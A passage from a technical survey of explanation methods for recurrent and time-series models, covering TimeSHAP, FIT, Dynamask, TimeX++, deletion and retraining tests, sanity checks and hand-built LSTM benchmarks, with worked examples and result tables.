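Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, made Shapley values practical for long sequences. They adapted KernelSHAP, a general method that estimates the values from a sample of combinations. People had applied such methods to recurrent networks by changing only the latest input and freezing the hidden state, which gives earlier events no credit at all. TimeSHAP changes the whole sequence:

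1. Choose a set of events to keep, and replace all the others with the average values in the training data.
2. Run the model on the altered sequence, and repeat for many sets.
3. Fit a linear function g(z) = w_0 + Σ_i w_i z_i to the outputs, where z_i is 1 if event i was kept and 0 otherwise.
4. Take w_i as the Shapley value of event i.

The fit weights each set that keeps k of m events by (m − 1) / [C(m, k) · k · (m − k)], where C(m, k) is the number of such sets. Sets that keep almost all or almost none of the events get the largest weights.

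Bento and colleagues tested the method on a GRU network that detects stolen bank accounts. The median flagged sequence had about 139 events, and the 32,000 combinations they allowed are a negligible fraction of the 2^139 possible ones. They therefore group older events into a single unit. The algorithm splits the sequence into an older and a newer part, starting at the latest event. Two parts have only four combinations, so four model calls give their exact Shapley values. The algorithm then moves the split back one event at a time until the older part's Shapley value is below 0.025.

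Grouping old events reduced the median sequence length from 138.5 events to 14, and the share of sequences short enough for an exact calculation rose from 10 to 58 percent. The scores became more stable but still varied considerably. Their standard deviation over ten runs fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times the average score. However, grouping can hide important old events if their effects cancel out.

On average, the event that the network was scoring contributed 41 percent of the fraud score, and earlier events contributed the rest. In one account with 286 events, the current transaction contributed only 0.001 to a score of 0.84, while a change of account settings four events earlier contributed 0.48. Fraud analysts recognised the pattern of a settings change, a login and a transfer, which mainly shows that the explanation is plausible. A later audit provides better evidence. The client's age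 had high Shapley values, and the audit found more false alarms for older clients, though other features that vary with age could have caused the disparity.

TimeSHAP explains a single prediction, but some hospital models make a new prediction at every time step. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts it to intensive-care records by explaining each prediction from the time steps up to that point.

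### FIT

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, turned the question around. Their method, FIT, keeps one new measurement, removes the others that arrived at the same time, and checks how much of the change in the prediction remains. The score for measurement i at time t is

I(i, t) = KL(p_now ‖ p_before) − KL(p_now ‖ p_i)

Here p_before is the prediction from the data up to time t − 1, p_now is the prediction after adding all the new measurements, and p_i is the prediction after adding only measurement i. To compute p_i, a separate recurrent network samples likely values for the other new measurements, given the patient's history and measurement i, and FIT averages the model's predictions over these samples.

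Suppose new measurements raise a patient's risk of death from 0.1 to 0.8, a KL divergence of 1.36. If the new blood pressure alone would have raised it to 0.7, the remaining divergence is 0.03 and blood pressure scores 1.34. If the new heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 0.2, it scores 0.53. The two scores add up to more than 1.36, so they can't be read as shares of the total change.

FIT scores a measurement only by its immediate effect. If the measurement combines with another to change the prediction six hours later, the score doesn't include that change. Tonekaboni and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a generator that covers several time steps.

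FIT's accuracy depends heavily on using sampled values. On simulated data with known informative readings, FIT ranked an informative reading above an uninformative one 72 percent of the time. This fell to 53 percent when the previous value was carried forward instead, and to 48 percent, no better than guessing, when the average was used.

FIT requires a trained generator, and then one model call per sample for every measurement at every time step. Scoring 200 patients, each with 48 hours of 27 measurements, took 353 seconds, compared with 126 seconds for integrated gradients.

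### Learning what to hide

Dynamask, from Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, searches for a small set of readings that is enough to preserve the prediction. It gives every reading a mask value m between 0 and 1 and mixes the reading with an average μ of its neighbours in time:

x̃ = m x + (1 − m) μ

A value of 1 leaves the reading unchanged, and 0 replaces it with the local average. In the series 1, 1, 4, 1, 1, replacing the peak with a three-step average turns the 4 into a 2. Crabbé and van der Schaar chose local averages because a model often responds to a pattern in time, such as a sudden rise in blood pressure, and smoothing the series removes that pattern.

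The method then adjusts the mask by gradient descent, with one forward and one backward pass per step. It minimises the change in the prediction plus a penalty that pushes a chosen fraction of the mask values to 1 and the rest to 0. A user can start with a small fraction and increase it to see readings appear roughly in order of importance.

Like SWING, which explains changes in risk, Dynamask can miss a blood pressure that is dangerously low but constant. Dynamask hides a reading by replacing it with the local average, which in this case equals the reading. Hiding it therefore changes nothing, and the penalty favours a mask value of 0, which marks the reading as unimportant.

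The methods treat redundant evidence very differently. This table applies the idea behind each one to the two-word classifier, in the version where either word is enough and in the version that needs both:

| Scores of the two words | Either word is enough | Both words are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Keep only this word (the idea behind FIT) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
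| Smallest sufficient set (the idea behind Dynamask) | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Dynamask fits a new mask for every sequence. TimeX instead trains a surrogate, a second network that is easier to interpret, to behave like the original, according to *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. Its successor, TimeX++, trains a network to choose the readings. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, describe a recent version:

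1. An extractor network gives every reading a probability of being important, and sampling from these probabilities produces a mask of zeros and ones.
2. A generator network turns the masked series into a complete one that resembles real data.
3. The original classifier processes the generated series.
4. Training rewards the two networks when the classifier gives the same label as before. It penalises series that don't resemble the data, masks that stray from a preset density, and masks that break up into isolated points.

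After training, explaining a new series takes one pass through the extractor. But if the generator has learned what series of each class look like, it may put back evidence that the mask removed. The classifier would then give the same label partly because of readings that the explanation doesn't highlight. The density is also chosen in advance. Zheng and colleagues set it to 0.5 by default, so the density penalty is lowest when every reading has a 50% chance of selection.

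### Inputs unlike any the model has processed

TimeX++ needs a generator because a sequence with missing parts is often off-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data. Training doesn't determine how a network should respond to such an input. The output may change because the model needed the missing step, or because the altered sequence is off-distribution.

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a text, as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Often only one or a few words were left, and they made no sense to people, but the model remained as confident as it had been about the full text. The model may have relied on those words, but it had not trained on such fragments, so its confidence in them may mean very little.

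*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) proposes training the model on inputs with parts removed, so that it learns to handle such inputs before anyone explains its predictions. This deals with the cause of the problem, but, as with redesigned attention, the explanations describe only the newly trained model.

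Two time-series models can agree on all real data and still respond differently when a time step is removed. Suppose consecutive readings x_1 and x_2 are always equal in the real data. Model A predicts x_2, and model B predicts x_2 + 5(x_2 − x_1). When both readings are 2, both models predict 2. Replacing x_1 with 0 leaves model A's prediction at 2 but raises model B's to 12, so x_1 has a leave-one-out score of −10 in model B.

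*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* counts such a score as an error, because the two models never differ on data that can occur. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know what drives predictions on real patients, but an engineer worried about a faulty sensor would want the −10, because a first reading stuck at 0 would raise model B's prediction to 12.

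### Neighbouring steps with the same information

Replacing a removed reading with a likely value avoids strange inputs, but it can hide the reading's effect on the output because neighbouring time steps usually carry much the same information. Suppose a model outputs x_2 and ignores x_1, and both readings are 2. If x_2 is usually close to x_1, the likely value for a missing x_2 is also 2. Removing x_2 then changes nothing, so its leave-one-out score is 0 even though it is the only input the model uses.

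Shapley values with likely replacements have the opposite problem, because they can give credit to a reading the model ignores. With x_1 alone, the method fills in 2 for x_2, and the prediction is already 2. Each reading therefore gets a value of 1, although the model never uses x_1. Replacing missing readings with the average gives 0 for x_1 and 2 for x_2, which is correct for this model. However, average replacements can create impossible inputs, whereas likely replacements follow the patterns in the data.

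*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods* tests this with three small linear models and records the score of the first reading. WinIT extends FIT by adding up effects on later predictions. ShapTime is another Shapley method for time series.

| Method | Model ignores the first reading | Model uses it | Model uses it only on unrealistic inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score, according to the paper | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
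| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The methods with realistic replacements never gave false credit, but FIT and WinIT missed a reading that the model used, and Dynamask barely detected it. The paper also claims that Shapley values with either fixed or likely replacements credit a reading that the model ignores. This is true for likely replacements, as in the example above, but it can't be true for fixed ones, because changing an ignored input never changes the output. The paper's own scores of 0.00 for KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP are consistent with this.

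Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, measured how redundancy affects the scores of a trained LSTM. Their method computes a Shapley value for every reading of every variable, but it divides up the accuracy of a forecast rather than the forecast itself:

v(S) = −(actual value − forecast using only the readings in S)²

A positive score means that keeping the reading made the forecast more accurate. Computing the score requires the actual value, so the method can't explain a forecast at the time someone has to act on it.

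TempShap estimates the values by replacing every reading with its training average, then restoring the readings one at a time in a random order. It then repeats the process in the reverse order. With 24 hours of 14 weather variables, or 336 readings, each order takes 337 model calls, while an exact calculation would need 2^336. The paper's profiles of real data use 32 pairs of orders, or about 21,600 calls per forecast. For a linear model, a single pair gives the exact values.

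In a synthetic test, two variables were noisy copies of the signal that determined the target. When their correlation was 0.98, their leave-one-out scores added up to only 50 percent of the accuracy lost by removing both, while their TempShap scores added up to 104 percent. Leave-one-out gives 50 percent if the network averages two copies of a signal s. Blanking one copy halves the forecast and causes a squared error of s²/4, while blanking both causes an error of s², so the two scores add up to half of the joint loss. When the correlation was only 0.20, the two methods gave similar results.

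The share also depends on what counts as a unit. When Zhao and colleagues removed whole variables instead of single readings, the same pair's exact Shapley values came to about three and a half times its joint loss. They point out that removing a variable's entire history while leaving its copy in place takes the input far from real data. TimeSHAP also changes the units by grouping old events, so its scores for recent events may depend partly on where the grouping stops.

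On real data, TempShap's advantage over leave-one-out disappeared when deleted readings were replaced with likely values instead of averages. Deleting the readings TempShap ranked highest did more damage than deleting those leave-one-out ranked highest in 26 of 27 runs with averages, but in only 11 of 27 with likely values.

### When is a measurement absent?

In hospital records, most measurements are missing most of the time because staff take them irregularly. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders* removes a measurement by deleting the event, replacing its value with the median for that variable, or replacing it with the patient's nearest other value in time. The paper treats the last method as the main version because it best approximates a realistic record.

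These removals correspond to different clinical questions. Deleting a lactate test gives the record of a patient whose doctors didn't order one. That record may be realistic, but it loses the information that somebody was worried enough to order the test. Replacing the result with the median gives the record of a patient whose test was ordered and came back typical. Copying the nearest value gives the record of a patient whose lactate hadn't changed.

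Data preparation can also make removal ineffective. Tonekaboni and colleagues divided each patient's stay into hours and repeated every laboratory result until the next one arrived. If one test is at 6 a.m. and the next is at noon, the first result fills six time steps. Blanking one of them leaves five copies, so a method that removes one hour at a time could give the test a low score even if the prediction depended on the result.

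## How can faithfulness be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Nobody can look up which time steps a trained LSTM depended on, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They delete the inputs with the highest scores, retrain the network without them, randomize its parameters, or compare one method's scores with another's. Each test relies on an assumption about how a faithful explanation should behave, and the result can mislead when that assumption is wrong.

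### Deletion tests

Many of the experiments described so far were deletion tests, which remove inputs in order of their scores. DeYoung and colleagues introduced the two most common measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in 2020, in a benchmark called ERASER. If F is the probability of the predicted class, they are:

- comprehensiveness = the average over k of F(x) − F(x without its top k inputs)
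- sufficiency = the average over k of F(x) − F(only the top k inputs of x)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Liu and colleagues average over the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words.

Suppose a classifier reads "A dull and awful film". It starts from a score of −1, adds 2 for "dull" and 3 for "awful", and turns the total into a probability with σ. The full review scores 4, so its probability of being negative is 0.982. The table compares three explanations, using k = 1 and k = 2:

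| Top two words | Probability without the top one, top two | Probability with only the top one, top two | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful, dull | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.881, 0.982 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| dull, film | 0.881, 0.881 | 0.731, 0.731 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| a, and | 0.982, 0.982 | 0.269, 0.269 | 0 | 0.71 |

Both measures put the explanations in the right order, but they use only the ranking of the words, so scores of 3 and 2 for "awful" and "dull" would do no better than scores of 300 and 2. Redundancy also affects both measures. If either word alone were enough for the prediction, even a perfect explanation would have a comprehensiveness of 0 at k = 1.

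A more serious problem is that texts with missing words differ from those the model was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of a similar mismatch on an image classifier. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each image's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent. A network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5 percent, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there. The original network failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

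Comparing a method with random deletion in the same network only partly controls for how unfamiliar the altered inputs are to the network. If one ranking leads to deleting a solid block and another to deleting scattered points, the resulting inputs may be unfamiliar to different degrees.

### Removing inputs and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network after each deletion. Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

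1. Score the inputs of every training and test example with the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10 percent, for example, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training data, and measure its accuracy on the altered test data.
4. Repeat with larger fractions, and compare the accuracies with those after random deletion.

The altered examples are no longer off-distribution for the new network, because it has trained on examples like them. If its accuracy falls further than it does after random deletion, the deleted inputs held information that the new network couldn't find elsewhere. Hooker and colleagues argue that the original network very probably used that information too.

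But ROAR tests a retrained network, not the one the scores were meant to explain. Suppose three sensors give the readings x_1 = z + n, x_2 = n and x_3 = n, where z is the signal and n is noise that all three share. A model can recover z exactly as x_1 − ½x_2 − ½x_3. Setting x_2 to 0 changes this model's output to z + ½n. A retrained model could still recover z exactly by learning x_1 − x_3. x_2 would then seem unimportant under ROAR, although the original model relied on it.

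The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining have a similar structure. Only 4 of the 16 inputs contain the signal, but all 16 contain much stronger noise from a shared source. When they deleted the 12 inputs without signal first, a linear model that they hadn't retrained quickly got worse. They treat this as a false alarm, but a linear model can use those 12 inputs to cancel the noise in the other 4, so the original model may have depended on them.

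On three sets of images, Hooker and colleagues found that gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random deletion. Two other methods did far better, one averaging squared gradients over noisy copies of the image and the other taking the variance of the gradients across those copies. They seemed to delete whole objects, while the others made more scattered deletions. Because neighbouring pixels are alike, a retrained network can fill in scattered gaps more easily than a missing object. Part of the result may therefore reflect the shape of the deletions, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent blurriness bias in the scores. A retrained network could fill in gaps in slowly changing sensor data in the same way.

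### Recursive ROAR for text

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text and tried to solve the problem of redundancy. In their example, a reviewer calls a movie great and says they really liked it. A faithful explanation might highlight only "great", but a network retrained without that word can still use "liked". Their version, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the scores with each retrained network before deleting more words. If the new network relies on "liked", a faithful method should now highlight that word, and the test will delete it next.

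They masked words in steps of 10 percent and summarised the results in one score. The score is the area between the performance curves for random masking and for the method, divided by the area between the random curve and the performance with every word masked. If performance averages 80 under random masking and 70 under the method, and is 50 with every word masked, the score is (80 − 70) / (80 − 50), or 33 percent. A score of 0 means the method did no better than random masking. The table gives the scores for bidirectional LSTMs with attention. The bAbI tasks are short artificial stories with questions.

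| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI, task 1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI, task 2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI, task 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

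No method is best on every dataset. Integrated gradients rank first on both sets of film reviews but last on language inference (SNLI), and they take about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients. Attention is among the best methods on every dataset except SST. Some estimates are imprecise, with confidence intervals of 10 points or more on either side. Performance usually dropped most within the first 10 or 20 percent of words, so the methods seem to rank the top words better than the rest.

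These results support attention more strongly than most of the earlier experiments did, and they concern words rather than hidden states. They show that LSTMs of this kind tend to attend to words that a newly trained network can't do without. They don't show that a particular trained LSTM used those words, and Madsen and colleagues say that their test evaluates an architecture, not an individual model. Recursion also widens the gap between the tested networks and the original one, because each later deletion is based on the scores of a newly trained network.

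Retraining creates another problem, which Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. The scores explain the correct label, so the choice of words to mask depends on that label. If a method masks "bad" in negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones that say "not bad", a retrained network can learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Its accuracy then stays high, and the method looks less faithful than it is. This might explain some of the negative values in the table. Both methods that scored below 0 on SNLI keep the sign of a word's effect, so they pick out evidence for the correct label more selectively than the other two.

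### Keeping the best time steps instead

*TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) uses retraining to test explanations of time-series classifiers, but keeps the highest-scoring time steps and masks the others with zeros. The paper aims to show that its own network, also called TimeSliver, gives better scores than existing methods.

TimeSliver cuts a series into short overlapping segments and describes each one in two ways. A convolution computes learned features Q, and a simple count Z records how often the readings fall into each of several ranges. The network multiplies every count by every feature and adds the products over all segments:

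P_ij = Σ_k Z_ki Q_kj

A linear layer then predicts the class from P. Each segment has its own term in the sum, and the convolution covers only that segment, so there is little context mixing to undo. The scores are computed from these terms and the gradient of the class score with respect to P. Pandey and colleagues rescale the terms to keep large readings from dominating, so the final scores don't add up to the output.

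For the test, they retrained four kinds of network, none of them recurrent, on the retained time steps. The table gives the average accuracy as the share of retained steps rises from 0 to 100 percent:

| Method | Animal sounds | Sleep stages | Machine faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 67.9 | 62.7 | 73.9 |
| Attention tracing | 69.2 | 63.2 | 76.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 63.7 | 83.2 | 93.7 |
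| TimeX++ | 73.2 | 74.1 | 87.9 |
| TimeSliver | 74.3 | 84.0 | 93.9 |

TimeSliver has the highest value on all three datasets, but its lead over integrated gradients on sleep stages is about the size of the standard deviations. Attention tracing, which uses a transformer's attention weights, is hardly better than random on two datasets. The methods explained different networks, and the test averaged results over four other networks. The test therefore measures whether the retained steps help predict the class, which is only indirect evidence of what any one network used.

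Hooker and colleagues tried both removing and keeping inputs, and found that keeping them separated the methods much less clearly. Pandey and colleagues prefer keeping inputs for time series because the relevant information is often spread over many steps.

Class leakage is more dangerous in this version because it makes a method look better, whereas in ROAR it makes a method look worse. For example, a worthless method might keep only the first reading when the original network predicts class A, and only the last when it predicts class B. A retrained network could then infer the original prediction by checking which reading is nonzero, even if both readings are pure noise. On the sleep data, accuracy dropped sharply when the networks received every time step. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to time steps that count against the correct class. Leakage could also explain it, since complete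 series have no mask to reveal the class.

### Scrambling the parameters

A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so its explanations should differ from those of a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), along with a second in which the network trains on random labels. They tested methods for image classifiers, and according to Chaszczewicz, only two fully passed. Most of the others produced similar-looking heat maps of a handwritten 0 whether the network had trained on real or random labels. For some methods, the difference was hard to see but showed up in numerical measures.

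The result can depend on the random values. Gradient times input gives exact scores for the recurrence h_t = a h_(t−1) + x_t, whatever the value of a. For the inputs 4, 1, 1, 1 and a = 0.5, the scores are 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the last input is the most important. Changing a to 0.8 gives 2.05, 0.64, 0.8 and 1, which makes the first input the most important. Changing a to 0.3 instead gives 0.11, 0.09, 0.3 and 1, and the last input remains the most important.

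An LSTM could fail the check for a similar reason. With small random weights and no biases, its forget gates are close to 0.5, so a gradient shrinks to about 0.1 percent of its size after ten steps. The untrained network's heat map therefore highlights the last few time steps. If the trained network also depends mainly on recent steps, the two maps will look alike even though both are faithful. Chaszczewicz reports a more general objection of this kind, which Yona and Greenfeld made in 2021. A failed check doesn't prove that the method ignores the parameters, because the failure may be due to the combination of method, network and task.

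Passing the randomisation check also proves little, because a method that computed its scores from the parameters by an arbitrary formula would pass. Its scores would change completely after randomisation. The check can detect methods whose scores barely depend on the network, but it can't identify which of the others describe the network correctly.

### Does a supporting input really support the prediction?

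Comprehensiveness and sufficiency hardly detect errors of sign. Liu and colleagues grouped explanations by how often they had the wrong sign and found nearly the same scores on existing measures in every group. In their own test, they remove the top-ranked input, and the explanation fails if the model's confidence moves in the opposite direction from the one that input's sign implies. To reduce the influence of any one kind of off-distribution input, they average the results over three ways of removing a word: deleting it, setting its attention weight to 0, and replacing it with a mask.

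They also split attention times gradient into its parts to learn why it does much better than raw attention. The table gives the percentage of explanations that failed. The last dataset contains questions about images.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Attention times the sign of the gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Attention times the size of the gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |
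| Attention times gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a method must be able to give negative scores. The table also shows that attention times the size of the gradient, which is never negative, fails at most about as often as attention times only the gradient's sign, and much less often on AG News. It must avoid these failures by choosing different top inputs, which more often support the prediction.

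Integrated gradients can give negative scores but still failed 23 percent of the time with one convolutional text model and 4 percent of the time with one image model. Almost every method also failed more often as Liu and colleagues added layers to the networks.

The test checks only one input per example, and it counts a change in confidence of 0.0001 the same as a change of 0.5. It also assumes that a score should have the same sign as the effect of removing the input, which isn't true of every kind of score. For instance, relevance propagation gave its largest score, +1, to a step that erased most of a memory cell's earlier content and wrote +1 into the memory. The score matches what the step wrote, but the explanation would fail the test because blanking that step raised the output.

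Pandey and colleagues ran a related check, this time without retraining, by masking the 2 percent of time steps with the most negative attributions. If the attributions are right, the predicted class's score should rise. On sleep stages, it rose by 0.26 with TimeSliver and 0.16 with integrated gradients, and fell by 0.11 with random steps. On animal sounds, it fell whichever method chose the steps. Pandey and colleagues take this to mean that most of the recordings contain nothing that counts against the predicted class.

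### Agreement between methods

Jain and Wallace's first argument against attention was that its rankings agreed poorly with those from gradients and leave-one-out scores. This counts against attention only if the other scores are a suitable standard. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) checked whether more recent methods agree with one another. It compared integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, two approximations of Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text. Agreement between their rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, averaged 0.35 for a bidirectional LSTM and 0.09 for DistilBERT, a small transformer, excluding pairs in which one method is built on the other. Attention's average agreement with these methods was 0.18 for the LSTM and 0.16 for DistilBERT.

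Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, give fuller results. IMDb and SST-2 have one text per example, and the other datasets have two:

| Pair of methods | IMDb | SST-2 | MNLI | Quora | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM: attention, integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| LSTM: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
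| LSTM: two Shapley approximations | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| DistilBERT: integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| DistilBERT: two Shapley approximations | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The two Shapley methods are the most troubling case because they are supposed to estimate the same quantity. Their rankings on DistilBERT are nearly unrelated, so at least one of them must be a poor estimate.

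Low agreement can also result from how a method is run. In the 2021 paper, LIME used 250 altered copies per text, and its agreement with integrated gradients on IMDb was 0.25 for the LSTM. In the 2022 paper, LIME used 1,000 copies and the agreement was 0.65, while the correlations that didn't involve LIME stayed the same. But on SST-2, the agreement fell from 0.62 to 0.50.

The choice of τ also matters. Suppose two methods agree on the two most important words of a 20-word sentence and order the other 18 at random. Of the 190 pairs of words, they are certain to agree on only 37, and τ averages 0.19. That is about as low as the values for attention, although a reader who cares only about the top words would see perfect agreement. Neely and colleagues show a film-review sentence in which almost all the methods highlight "technically", yet their average τ is 0.01. But they also cite work by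 Krishna and colleagues that found considerable disagreement even among the top words.

Even perfect agreement between methods wouldn't prove that any of them is faithful. In a linear model with a reference of 0, gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values and leave-one-out scores are identical, so high agreement may only mean that the network is close to linear. Methods can also share an error, especially when one is built on another. Low agreement doesn't show that a method is wrong, either. One method may measure how sensitive the output is to each input, and another how much of the output each input accounts for. Both can be correct and still rank the inputs differently.

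The weak correlations that Jain and Wallace reported, and the higher ones that Mohankumar and colleagues achieved with their redesigned LSTMs, are therefore not evidence for or against the faithfulness of attention. Both papers also have evidence that doesn't depend on agreement. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights and Mohankumar and colleagues' removal tests need to be judged separately.

Neely and colleagues suggest trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuitions about the task. This would measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

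### What axioms can guarantee

Some researchers derive a method from axioms, which are properties that any good score should have, instead of running experiments. Completeness, for example, guarantees that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a reference input, but not that a user can answer their question with them.

Suppose two networks each take a single reading, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. Network A outputs the reading itself. Network B's output rises from 0 to 2 as the reading goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily to 1 as the reading reaches 1. Both outputs are 1 higher than at the reference, so any complete method gives the reading a score of 1 in both networks. But a slightly higher reading would raise A's output and lower B's, and nobody could work out from the scores which network would do which.

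Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). It applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, when the models come from a class flexible enough to include functions like B, as neural networks do. Linear means roughly that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. Under these conditions, for some questions about how the model behaves near the input, no rule that uses only the scores can be guaranteed to do better than random guessing.

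This is a worst-case statement. It doesn't show that integrated gradients usually mislead on the networks people train, many of which may behave more like A than B. It also doesn't cover plain gradients, which aren't complete. In the example, the plain gradients, 1 and −2, correctly give the direction of a small change.

Bilodeau and colleagues also argue that narrower questions can be answered reliably. Once a user has specified what they want to know, running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can work better than a complicated attribution method. If B's output keeps falling at the same rate, raising the reading from 1 to 1.1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.8, which a user can find with two model calls. A doctor could change one blood pressure reading and see whether the predicted risk falls. The answer holds only for that change in that patient, and the altered record still has to resemble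 those the model was trained on.

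## Which methods find the inputs that matter when the answer is known?

Another way to test explanations is to design a task in which only certain inputs can determine the correct output. Researchers train a network on the task, check that it gives the correct outputs, and see whether an explanation method scores those inputs highest. They have done this with arithmetic, spliced documents, planted words and artificial sensor data, and the best method varied by task.

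### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues included a simple task of this kind in their 2019 comparison. Each time step holds a pair of numbers, one of which is 0. The nonzero number is in the first position at two random steps and in the second position at all the others. The network must add the two nonzero numbers in the first position, or subtract the later one from the earlier one. Each of these two numbers should therefore get its signed contribution as a score, and every other step should get 0.

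For each version, they trained 50 LSTMs with a single hidden unit and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The table gives the correlation of the scores with the earlier and later number, and the share of the total absolute score that went to those two steps:

| Method | Addition: correlations | Addition: share | Subtraction: correlations | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.98, −0.99 | 98% |
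| Relevance propagation, all to the signal | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.99, −0.99 | 99% |
| Contextual decomposition | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | −0.26, −0.50 | 49% |
| Blanking one step | 1.00, 1.00 | 100% | 0.99, −0.69 | 25% |
| Relevance propagation, equal division | 0.29, 0.51 | 54% | 0.08, −0.29 | 42% |
| Relevance propagation, in proportion | 0.01, 0.10 | 18% | 0.03, −0.08 | 15% |

On subtraction, the proportional rule did no better than spreading the scores evenly over all the steps, which would give the two relevant steps about 15 percent. Arras and colleagues left out the squared gradient because it did badly, as expected, since it doesn't account for the size of the input.

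Addition doesn't depend on order, but for subtraction the LSTM must use its gates to keep track of which number came first. Arras and colleagues suspect that blanking failed on subtraction because the network had always received two relevant numbers in training. This could explain errors at the two relevant steps, but three quarters of the score went to the other steps. Those steps probably received scores because blanking any step produces the pair (0, 0), which never occurs in training.

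They regard the task as a minimum test that a method should pass before anyone trusts it on harder problems. The task also favours gradient times input, which is exact for a linear network but did much worse than relevance propagation in their deletion test on film reviews.

### LSTMs with weights set by hand

A trained network can solve a task in a way the researchers didn't intend. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, ruled this out by choosing the weights of four LSTMs by hand. One decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Two detect certain ordered pairs of letters, such as an a anywhere before a b, and the fourth predicts which closing bracket must come next. All four solve their tasks perfectly.

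The counting network adds 0.46 to its memory for each a, subtracts 0.46 for each b, and outputs the tanh of the memory. Every letter changes the memory by the same amount, so Hao expected a and b to have scores of roughly equal size and opposite sign. For "aaab", the memory ends at 0.92 and the output is 0.73. Blanking an a lowers the output by 0.30, but blanking the b raises it by only 0.15, because tanh flattens as the memory grows. The unequal scores correctly measure the effect of removing each letter, even though the network treats the letters symmetrically.

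The methods did worse on the pair detectors. In "aacb", both a's and the b matter and the c doesn't, but some heat maps highlighted the c or missed an a. Missing an a can be correct for a removal score, since the other a is enough to complete the pair, but highlighting the c is harder to justify.

Hao tested occlusion, gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and relevance propagation, and all five produced wrong heat maps for at least some of the networks. The three gradient methods could give different maps for nearly identical networks, and relevance propagation sometimes returned zeros because of rounding.

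These failures may be more common in hand-built networks than in trained ones. Hao kept gates open by giving them inputs of 50, where the slope of σ is about 2 × 10⁻²². A gradient can't pass through such a gate, but trained gates are usually less extreme.

### Spliced documents and verb agreement

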